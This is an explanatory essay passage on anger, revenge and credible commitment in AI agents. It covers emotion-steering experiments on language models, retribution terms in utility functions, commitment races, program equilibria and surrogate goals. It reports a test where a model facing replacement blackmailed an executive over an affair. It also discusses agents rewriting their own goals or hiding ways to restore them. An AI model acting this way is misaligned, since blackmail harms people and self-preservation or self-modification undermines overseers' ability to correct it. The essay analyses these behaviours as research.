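De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale later found that a program's emotional displays tended to affect people more when they believed another person was controlling the program. People may doubt that a program will act on its anger, or they may care more about upsetting a person than a program.

### Language models told to be angry

A language model learns to predict the next words in an enormous amount of human writing, and a written instruction, called a prompt, can make it play a role. In early work on emotion in games, Mozikov and colleagues (2024) and others told a model to feel an emotion or added an emotional sentence to its prompt.

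*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) used prompts to assign emotions to buyers and sellers in price negotiations. Five language models negotiated over 350 real consumer products under two budget conditions, with each side assigned one of six emotions, for 36 combinations. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39 percent of negotiations and happy buyers in 28.91 percent. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing to the buyer, an angry buyer would have to gain about 74 times as much from each deal as a happy one to do equally well. However, happy buyers got worse prices than fearful ones.

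Anger stopped these buyers from taking deals but seems to have had much less effect on the sellers. Luca and colleagues found that a buyer's emotion mainly influenced whether the buyer accepted an offer, while the seller's own emotion shaped the concessions. The angry responder in the ten-dollar game gained because she rejected $1 and accepted $4, whereas a buyer that rejects nearly everything gives the seller no reason to offer more.

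### Models that punish without being told to

Some language models retaliate without being told to be angry. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 1,017 people with four models released in 2024 and 2025. They ran each model once for each person, giving it that person's age, sex and personality scores.

In this game, the player watches one person divide 30 points with another, in splits from 15:15 to 20:10. The player has 10 points and can give up a stated number of them, between 0 and 9, to reduce the divider's share to zero. Everyone played 60 rounds with a new pair each time, so punishing could not earn the player better treatment later.

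People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing required more of their own points. The models punished at a high rate once the split reached 16:14, and larger inequalities made little difference. When punishing requires 9 points, an observer who punishes a 16:14 split gives up nine tenths of her points because someone else took one point more than an equal share. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

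The researchers also asked players how they felt after seeing each split. They trained a separate program to predict the decisions and measured how much the reported emotion and the price shifted its predictions towards punishment (positive numbers) or away from it (negative numbers).

| Player | Reported emotion | Price of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.189 | −0.286 |
| o3-mini | 0.567 | −0.229 |
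| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.556 | −0.182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.444 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.079 | 0.142 |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, punished more often when punishing cost it more. The two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to this cost more like people than the other models did, so newer models may be less extreme.

Anger works as a commitment only if it makes someone punish even when punishing is costly and useless, and this punishment nominally was both. But the points were worth nothing to the models. The experiment also could not show whether the punishment deterred anyone, because the researchers had fixed the splits in advance. And the observer had not been cheated herself, so her punishment was indignation on someone else's behalf.

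Three of the models punished much more often when the researchers asked them how they felt, and the increase was larger than in people. Liu and colleagues take this effect as evidence that the link between emotion and punishment is not merely copied from the training text. That seems too strong. Once a model reports a very negative feeling, the report becomes part of its input, and in human writing, people who say such things often go on to punish. Predicting what comes next could produce the same result without any separate emotional state.

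### Adding an emotion inside the model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as the model processes text. Researchers can compare the lists for angry texts with those for other texts to find a direction that represents anger. They then add a multiple of this direction to the lists the model produces during another task. This method, called activation steering, requires no angry words in the prompt.

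Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered 23 small models towards six emotions in seven games. When playing the responder in the ultimatum game, some models shifted their decisions in the direction that research on humans predicts. Steering changed Zamba2-2.7B's decisions by an average of 48 percent of the possible range, with a net movement of 34 percent in the expected direction. Gemma-3-4B's decisions changed by an average of 26 percent, but with no net movement.

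These averages combine anger with the other emotions, so they don't show what anger does. More seriously, steering the models in random directions changed their decisions by about as much. Across the games, emotional steering moved Llama-3.2-1B's decisions by 39 percent of the range, and random steering moved them by 40 percent. Emotional steering did move decisions further in the direction expected of people, but only by 6 percent of the range, compared with less than 1 percent for random steering. Most of the change therefore looks like general disturbance.

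In 18 of the 23 models, emotional steering changed decisions more when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Random steering also had a larger effect after written reasoning in 19 of the models, so the reasoning may amplify any disturbance. The result for emotional steering therefore may not be a true reversal of the cooling-off effect in Maastricht, although it looks like one.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that steering models towards sadness or disgust made most of them reject more ultimatum offers, as those emotions do in people. It suggests that this may be because the training text contains so much about the ultimatum game. If a model rejects offers because it has learned how sad people behave in this experiment, its rejections would be weak evidence of how it would behave in an unfamiliar dispute.

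### Anger and blackmail

The most relevant test of anger, reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), used an unfamiliar dispute. The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model made by Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions, then found a direction for each emotion in its internal activity on those stories.

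Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a blackmail test in which the model plays an email assistant at an invented company. The model reads that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him 22 percent of the time, although the released version rarely does. Steering the model towards calm made blackmail less common.

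Moderate steering towards anger made the model more likely to blackmail an executive over his affair. With strong steering, it told the whole company about the affair and so destroyed its own leverage. Blackmail gives the executive a reason to cooperate only while cooperating can still keep his secret. The strongly steered model harmed him regardless of what he did, as someone who hated him unconditionally would.

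The moderately angry model made more threats, but this doesn't show that it was committed to carrying them out. To test commitment, researchers would have the executive refuse the model's demand, make it clear to the model that exposing him could no longer prevent its replacement, and see whether it exposed him anyway. They would also have to let the executive know about the model's temper before he decided to replace it.

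### A temper that another instruction can remove

A model trained on human writing can imitate the furious people, forgiving people and people who calm down after an apology that appear in it, and the text the model is given helps determine which it imitates. In Luca and colleagues' experiment, the same models acted angry in some negotiations and happy in others because their prompts differed.

Prompting a model to act angry creates a poor commitment, because the model's owner can delete the instruction if anger starts losing deals. Jones, in Frank's example, couldn't turn off his temper this way. An opponent usually can't see the prompt that made the model angry, and may also be able to write a message that leads it to act calmly.

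Research on Claude's internal activity gives a further reason for doubt. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions mostly follow the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. When the model writes a story, they can follow a character's emotions and then return to the model's own. The researchers found no evidence that the assistant's emotion persists in continuing neural activity, as a person's bad mood might. The model can still look back at earlier text, so an insult can go on affecting it during the same conversation, but not in a new conversation that has no record of the insult.

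However, models do have some lasting tendencies. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which chat models showed stable levels of cooperation and spite across a series of repeated games. Training can change such tendencies. According to Anthropic, the later stages of Claude's training increased activity linked to gloom and reflection and reduced activity linked to exasperation. So a model could have a tendency to retaliate that does not depend on any particular prompt.

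But behaving consistently across games is a weaker test than resisting an instruction to stop. The models in *Outraged AI* punished less when the researchers merely left out the question about feelings. Lin and colleagues found slight evidence that emotional effects can persist. They used a simple program to flag decisions that emotional steering had probably changed, and asked the model to reconsider them. For Llama-3.2-3B, this only reduced the average change from 28.3 to 26.4 percent of the range. However, the steering was applied inside the model, and the second prompt only asked for reflection. A stricter test would be to tell an angry model to accept the next low offer and count how often it still refused.

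### Simulated agents that evolve a mood

Simulated agents can evolve an emotional disposition without learning from human writing. In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) start from Frank's account of guilt and anger and ask what kind of mood would evolve if nobody decided in advance what it should do.

In their simulation, 100 agents take turns eating from a shared supply that grows back. Agents that gain enough energy reproduce, and those that run out die. Each agent has a mood that responds to events such as hunger, injury or seeing others punished. If *M* is its present mood and *D* is the combined effect of the latest events, its next mood is

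(*M* + *αD*) × *β*,

where *α* is how strongly events affect it and *β* is how much of the mood lasts. The agent adds its mood, multiplied by a weight, to the amount it normally eats. A second weight does the same for the amount it lets others eat before punishing them. All these numbers start at random and evolve.

For example, suppose an agent with a neutral mood has a bad turn worth −1. If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.9, its mood falls to −0.45. It then eats 0.18 less than usual if its weight on eating is 0.4, or 0.18 more if the weight is −0.4.

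When agents could not punish each other, they evolved to eat more in a bad mood. Their populations grew while food was plentiful, then ate too much and collapsed. In the other condition, each agent checked how much the previous ten had eaten and punished any that exceeded its limit. Punishing took 0.6 units of energy from the target and 0.06 from the punisher. These agents evolved to eat less when in a bad mood and also after seeing others punished. Losing energy was now often a sign of punishment, so they could avoid more punishment by eating less. In some of these runs, the population avoided collapse.

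The mood that evolved is closer to guilt or caution than to anger. It restrains an agent that others might punish, whereas an angry agent would punish more after a loss. Anagnou and colleagues contradict themselves in one sentence about this, but they explain that agents losing energy punished less because punishing uses energy. Punishing uses little energy for each unit of harm done, but an agent that punished all ten of its predecessors would lose 0.6 units of energy in a turn, six times what it uses to stay alive.

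The design made anger unlikely to succeed. Agents did not know each other's limits before eating and could not tell which agents to avoid provoking. An agent that punished greed therefore shared the benefit with the whole population, as in a public goods game, and could not protect itself by building a reputation for anger.

Researchers have also applied an evolutionary method to the emotions that language models display in price negotiations. *EvoEmo* (2025) reports that buyers with evolved emotional profiles reached a deal nearly every time, and in fewer rounds than buyers with one fixed emotion or none. Negative emotions occasionally won a better price but made negotiations more likely to break down. The successful buyers changed their emotions during the talks, which may be good bargaining but is the opposite of a commitment, because a seller who knew about it could hold his price and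 wait for the anger to pass.

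## Could a designed agent carry a retribution term?

A prompt can make a language model act angry, but another prompt can undo it. A designer who wanted the anger to last would have to put a retribution term in the agent's utility function, making retaliation one of its goals. A capable enough agent might also add one to its own utility function.

### An agent that rewrites its own goals

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, suggested in 2008 that an AI could make its threats believable by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and then showing its opponent that it has this desire. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's. The orthogonality thesis holds that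 almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and his colleagues argue that among powerful rivals, an agent's goals would come to depend on how well it understands game theory, and therefore on its intelligence.

Their example is an AGI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. Such an agent normally has good reason to keep its goal. If it considers changing its goal to making thumbtacks, it judges the change by how many paperclips would result, and there would be fewer.

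An agent that values only paperclips can end up with more of them by acquiring a taste for revenge. Suppose a neighbour can steal 500 of its paperclips, and punishing him would use up 200 more. If the agent still values only paperclips after the theft, it won't punish him, so he has nothing to fear. If it acquires a taste for revenge beforehand and the neighbour can see this, he leaves the paperclips alone, and the agent keeps the 500 it would have lost.

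Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an agent to change its own utility function. The agent must expect the change to advance its existing goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone else does not meet the second condition, so it has no reason to change.

Visibility is the hardest requirement to meet. As in the models of hidden temper, a taste for revenge deters others only if they can see it. But the agent would do best by convincing others that it had acquired this taste without actually acquiring it, and they know this. It could show them its code, or a group of agents could submit their code to a program that reports only their utility functions. Even then, an agent might have hidden a mechanism that restores its old goals once the danger has passed.

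A designed agent's past behaviour is less informative than a person's, because the agent may have changed its goals since. It also has less to lose from a bad reputation, because after breaking its word it can rewrite itself and ask for trust again.

The argument shows that a calculating agent can have a reason to want a taste for revenge, but not that this is the best way for the agent to bind itself. A fixed rule to punish thieves would protect the paperclips just as well if the neighbour believed the agent would follow it, and the agent wouldn't have to want anyone to suffer.

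### A retribution term in numbers

A simple utility function with a retribution term is

*M* + *r* × *H*.

*M* is the agent's material objective, *H* is the harm it has done to a verified wrongdoer, and *r* is how much it values each unit of that harm. Here *H* counts only up to 10 for each wrong.

Suppose a wrongdoer gains 5, and the agent can then give up 2 to make him lose 10. If *r* is 0.3, his loss is worth 3 to the agent, which is more than the 2 it gives up, so it punishes him. It would not punish him if *r* were below 0.2.

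If the wrongdoer thinks he will be punished with probability *p*, he expects to gain 5 − 10*p* from the wrong, so he is deterred when *p* is above one half. But *p* depends on both whether the agent will catch him and whether its retribution term is real. If he sees an 80 percent chance of the first and a 60 percent chance of the second, *p* is 0.48, and he goes ahead.

The agent needs the cap because each unit of harm takes 0.2 from its own payoff but is worth 0.3 to it. Without a cap, it would keep hurting the wrongdoer for as long as it had the means. The avengers in Friedman and Singh's model stop without a cap because each further unit of harm satisfies them less.

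Suppose the agent has 1,000 dealings with honest partners and wrongly accuses 1 percent of them. It punishes ten innocent people, which reduces its own payoff by 20 and theirs by a total of 100. Its utility still rises by 10, because the retribution term adds 3 for each person it punishes after judging them guilty. The term therefore gives the agent no reason to improve its test for wrongdoing.

Successful deterrence increases the share of punishments that fall on innocent people. If an agent mistakenly punishes ten innocent people and also catches nine of ten real wrongdoers, ten of its nineteen punishments are mistakes. If the threat deters all wrongdoing, everyone the agent punishes is innocent.

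False accusations also weaken the deterrent, because honest partners can be punished too. If 1 percent of them lose 10, an honest partner expects to lose 0.1. To deter cheating, the chance of punishing a real wrong must then exceed 51 percent instead of 50. If the agent accused a fifth of honest partners, that chance would have to exceed 70 percent.

The term also gives the agent a reason to welcome some wrongs. Punishing brings it a net gain of 1, so it would prefer to suffer any wrong that caused it a smaller loss than that, and might try to provoke one. A designer could avoid this by instead subtracting *r* for each unit of harm the agent fails to inflict in response to a wrong, up to the cap. The agent would still gain 3 and lose 2 by punishing, but it would never be better off for having been wronged. However, it would be better off not finding out about wrongs, so someone else would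 have to investigate them.

### Buying off the avenger

A wrongdoer who has gained 5 and would lose 10 if punished has good reason to offer a settlement. With *r* at 0.3, punishing him raises the agent's utility by only 1, so the agent will accept any payment above 1. If the wrongdoer can make a final offer, he pays slightly more than 1 and keeps nearly 4. He still profits from the wrong, so the threat fails to deter him even though the agent would have carried it out.

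| *r* | Does it punish at a cost of 2? | Payment above which it drops the matter | Most it would pay to do 10 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | No payment needed | 1 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 5 | 7 |

To make the wrongdoer hand over everything he gained, *r* must be at least 0.7. But that agent would spend 7 to destroy 10, which makes any mistake or long dispute much more damaging. The designer could instead keep *r* small and forbid the agent from settling for less than 5. That rule, more than *r*, would then determine how much the agent recovers.

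### Recognising the term, and recognising a wrong

People can look for signs of intention in each other's faces. According to the research agenda that the Effective Altruism Foundation published in parts in December 2019, AI systems lack such evolved signals, including the credible signs of anger that Hirshleifer described. They may have better substitutes. For example, a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, might let an agent prove that it has a retribution term while keeping the rest of its code private.

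Reading the code may not be enough, though. In the agenda's example, two robots play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the program controls the other robot's finger. An advanced system may also lack an easily identifiable goal, in which case others would have to judge it by what it does.

The agent also has to recognise a wrong. Miller and colleagues compare someone who refuses to settle for less than $80 out of $100 with a barista who refuses to sell a latte for less than $3.95. Both withhold something unless the other side pays, but only the $80 demand looks like blackmail. An agent that punishes blackmail needs a definition that separates it from ordinary pricing, and opponents will look for demands that fall just outside that definition.

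Punishing in proportion to the wrong may conflict with deterring it. If the agent catches only one wrong in four, a punishment has to exceed 20 to deter a gain of 5. The ten innocent people in the example would then lose more than 200 in total instead of 100. When detection is poor, deterrence requires harsher punishment, but more of that punishment may also fall on the wrong people.

The cap doesn't end a feud if it applies to each wrong separately. Suppose two agents have the same term, and each treats the other's punishment as a new wrong. Each time both retaliate, each loses 12 and may then do another 10 of harm. The feud would end only if the cap covered the whole dispute or the agents accepted punishment within the cap as legitimate. People in public goods games often punish their punishers instead. Two agents would accept punishment as legitimate only if they agreed on who had committed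 the original wrong.

### Whether the agent would delete the term

An agent with a retribution term in its utility function has no reason to remove the term after being wronged. It would judge the change by its current utility function, which ranks punishing the wrongdoer above leaving him alone. For the same reason, a paperclip maximizer would not change its goal to making thumbtacks.

The agent's owner is more likely to remove the retribution term. Once somebody has done wrong, the owner saves 2 by switching the term off, and he may not care about revenge. A wrongdoer who expects this can ignore the agent's threat to retaliate. The owner could make the threat believable again by giving up his power to change the agent, much as Schelling's house buyer gave up the option to pay more. But then he couldn't stop the agent if it began punishing innocent people. This is probably the most serious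 risk in the design, because giving up that power makes mistakes hard to correct as well as making the threat credible.

### When two agents disagree about fairness

Even accurate, well-behaved agents can fight if they define a wrong differently. Suppose two agents must divide 100 units of fuel. The first can use all of it, but the second has room for only 60. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

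The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The first agent then gets 62.5 out of a possible 100, and the second gets 37.5 out of a possible 60. Economists have defended both rules. But if the first agent insists on 62.5 and the second on 50, their demands add up to 112.5 units, and each will think the other is trying to cheat it.

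Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, imagines two AGIs that have each modified themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One uses the Nash solution to define bullying, and the other uses Kalai–Smorodinsky. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war, although neither had set out to exploit anyone.

A retribution term makes such a war more likely once each agent classes the other as a wrongdoer. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10.

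In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each drives on 10 percent of the time, so they crash in 1 percent of games. Suppose instead that both have an *r* of 0.3 and each regards the other as a wrongdoer. A crash then feels like −7 instead of −10, because each gets some satisfaction from the other's loss, and winning feels like 1.3. Each now drives on about 18 percent of the time, and they crash in 3.2 percent of games.

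### The race to commit first

A driver in Chicken can win by visibly throwing out his steering wheel, because the other driver then has to swerve. Both drivers therefore want to do it first, which Kokotajlo calls a commitment race. The agents caught in it look only at the consequences of their actions, so they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to a threat they believe.

Suppose a driver can't see whether the other driver still has his steering wheel. If the other has thrown his away, the driver gets −10 by throwing out his own wheel and −1 by keeping it and swerving. If the other still has his and swerves, the driver gets 1 by throwing out his wheel and 0 by swerving too. He therefore gains on average by throwing out his wheel if he thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that the other already has. If both drivers think this, they both throw out their wheels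 and crash.

Both agents would do better if they learned more before committing, but an agent that waits may find that the other has already committed. Even a clever agent could therefore commit to a crude idea of fairness early on, while it still knows little. *The Commitment Races problem* also argues that devastating commitments are easier for an AGI to make than for a person. It took his father's murder to give the fictional swordsman Inigo Montoya a lifelong desire for revenge, whereas an AGI might only have to change its code.

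Visibility can make the race to commit better or worse. A country that watches its neighbour closely may notice a doomsday device before the neighbour finishes it. But, as Clifton observes, a driver has less reason to throw out his steering wheel if nobody can see him do it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) is more optimistic, but it describes the same difficulty when both sides commit before looking. The two sides could agree to ask for no more than an obviously fair share. This would work for two agents splitting $100 that both can use equally well, but in the fuel example, each side thinks a different split is obviously fair.

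Another remedy is to let each side withdraw its commitment if it clashes with the other's. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, and *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which it published in April 2026, explains why agents might refuse. In its example, two AIs that can't yet check what the other has done each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If one had promised to back down if they clashed, the other could exploit that by demanding more.

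### Programs that read each other's code

Agents may be able to commit themselves without valuing harm. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a bargainer must commit himself to "a conditional choice". Nigel Howard studied such choices in 1971, and Moshe Tennenholtz represented them as computer programs in 2004.

In Tennenholtz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. One such program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used for Gauthier's argument, two CliqueBots get 3 each, while a player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.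 CliqueBot's rule for defecting places no value on the other player's losses.

CliqueBot is brittle because it treats a program that does the same thing but contains an extra space as an outsider. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It looks for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. A defector can never exploit it if the proof system proves only true statements.

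Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs. One might expect both searches to fail, since each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another approach, a program that occasionally cooperates unconditionally and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates unconditionally and the chain ends. If the program cooperates unconditionally 5 percent of the time, a player who always defects against it averages 1.15, much less than the 3 he would get by cooperating.

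With three players, each simulation may have to simulate the other two players. At 5 percent, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

All these programs need substantial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency, in which a program receives only a probability for each program its opponent might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also produced more cooperation in a simulated population where more successful programs became more common.

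The same method could protect an agent from theft, using a visible rule to punish thieves without a retribution term that makes the agent enjoy finding them. However, programs don't solve the problem of fairness. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the fuel example, those outcomes include both 50–50 and 62.5–37.5 splits. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) criticises earlier work for studying such equilibria without considering what happens if the players fail to settle on the same one.

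Being able to read or simulate an opponent can also make new threats possible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a 2023 result that simulation can leave players worse off for this reason. It also cites experiments in which language models that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other.

### Contracts that somebody else enforces

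An agent could also sign a contract to forfeit 3 whenever it fails to punish a proven wrong. Punishing would lose it only 2, so it would punish even with *r* at zero. This has the same weakness as Schelling's bet, because the wrongdoer could pay the other party to the contract to release the agent. Clifton notes that the law usually won't help people bind themselves to threats. For example, a blackmailer can't arrange for the state to jail him if he fails to carry out his threat.

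A deposit avoids the need for punishment. Suppose each side hands 6 to a third party before dealing, and anyone found to have cheated forfeits their deposit to the victim. If cheats are always caught, a cheat gains 5 but loses 6. Mistakes also do less damage. Ten false findings in 1,000 honest dealings would move 60 from innocent people to their partners but destroy nothing, whereas the agent with a retribution term destroyed 120.

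However, the victim now profits from a false accusation, so the third party has to be hard to fool. If it catches only half of all cheats, the deposit must exceed 10. Deposits also require both sides to agree beforehand and to trust the enforcer, so they can protect a buyer from a seller but not a warehouse owner from a burglar.

### Surrogate goals

Even a threat that ought to work may fail, and someone then suffers the threatened harm. Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017 to make carrying out such threats harmless. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) explain the idea in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* using the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. His rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market.

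Bob gives his agent an extra goal of preventing Alice from burning $100, which it weighs as heavily as preventing her from spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to succeed, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing. Alice has to believe that the agent will treat the two threats alike. She also needs some small reason to choose the harmless one, so Bob might make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the advertising threat.

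Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 invented threats to test four ways of giving language models this goal. Simply instructing the model worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, made responses to the harmless threats match the usual responses much more closely. So did using separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary kind, and answer the translation. A version of this last method with a fine-tuned translator also did well.

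The separate prompts had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, they changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

The experiment used old models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers had to tell them not to give in to pointless threats, because even strong models had often given in. More importantly, the experiment tested only how the target responds, not whether a threatener would trust the surrogate goal enough to switch to the harmless threat.

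A retribution term fits badly with this scheme. If Alice values harm to Bob, burning money gives her none of the satisfaction that the advertisements would. She would keep threatening him with the advertisements, unless her own utility function counted the surrogate harm as real harm. If she were bound only by a rule or a contract, that rule or contract could allow burning money as a substitute.

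Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another, called a renegotiation program. Suppose one agent demands 50 percent of the say over a successor's values and another demands 80. Under their original programs, they would use a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but both agree to fight without the device, which is less destructive.

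This approach is promising for disputes like the one over fuel because the agents don't have to agree on what is fair. But agents may demand more if they expect conflict to be less destructive, so others might refuse to take part. The organisation thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. A developer could block them by accident by forbidding an AI ever to change its values, or by locking in a retribution term to make it credible.

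### Whether an agent should ever seek another's loss

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objects to valuing harm at all. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* quotes his view that anyone working out how to make another's goals fail is "doing it wrong". The post recommends repairing the damage and preventing more of it, with the wrongdoer paying some or all of the cost.

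Repayment alone is a weak deterrent. If a thief who takes 5 only has to return 5 when caught, he never loses by stealing and profits whenever he gets away with it. A commenter on the post adds that some damage can't be repaired, and that people who steal often and are rarely caught may not have enough money to pay for all they have done. In those cases, punishment may be the only deterrent left.

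The post's defenders can accept this. One suggests that an agent should look for ways to prevent a repetition, and should harm the wrongdoer only if nothing else would work. But if the two will never meet again and nobody else will hear of the wrong, harming the wrongdoer prevents nothing, so an agent that follows this advice can't credibly threaten to do so. The strongest reply to Yudkowsky's objection is that such an agent still has the problem anger was supposed to solve.

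The reply shows that an agent sometimes has to be committed to punishing, but not that it has to value the harm. In Yudkowsky's own method for bargaining, the responder accepts unfair demands rarely enough that the other agent gains nothing by making them. If the first agent demands 62.5 units of fuel and the second thinks 50 is fair, the second accepts slightly less than 80 percent of the time. The first then expects slightly less than the 50 it could have had by making a fair demand, while the second averages almost 30 instead of the nothing it would get by always refusing.

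Once the demand has been made, the second agent would always do better to accept, so it needs a binding rule that the first agent knows about. A simple commitment to refuse would also work if the other side knew about it, as another comment on *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* points out. Refusing only some of the time has the advantage that an honest disagreement doesn't always end in disaster.

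The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) supports part of Yudkowsky's objection. It defines spite as wanting, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other people's preferences for its own sake. By that definition, a retribution term is spite, even though it applies only to wrongdoers. In Hirshleifer's terms it would be a passion, and the cap and the test for wrongdoing separate it from plain malevolence.

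According to *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, spite makes conflict seem less bad and victory more rewarding, as in the game of Chicken above. It could also discourage well-intentioned AIs from forming alliances against dangerous ones. The organisation is more worried about AI systems acquiring spite by accident during training than about designers adding it on purpose. An agent trained to punish cheats might learn to enjoy punishing, and it might not learn the cap its designers intended.

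Removing all spite from an AI could also put it at a disadvantage in bargaining. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* warns that other AIs may offer a well-intentioned system worse deals if they see it as less spiteful, just as proposers offer less to a responder who accepts anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore asks which punishment policies would let AIs deter others without encouraging vengefulness. A visible rule with limited penalties seems a better candidate than a retribution term, because it can deter wrongs without giving the agent a reason to look for people to punish. But others may ignore the rule if they can't verify it.
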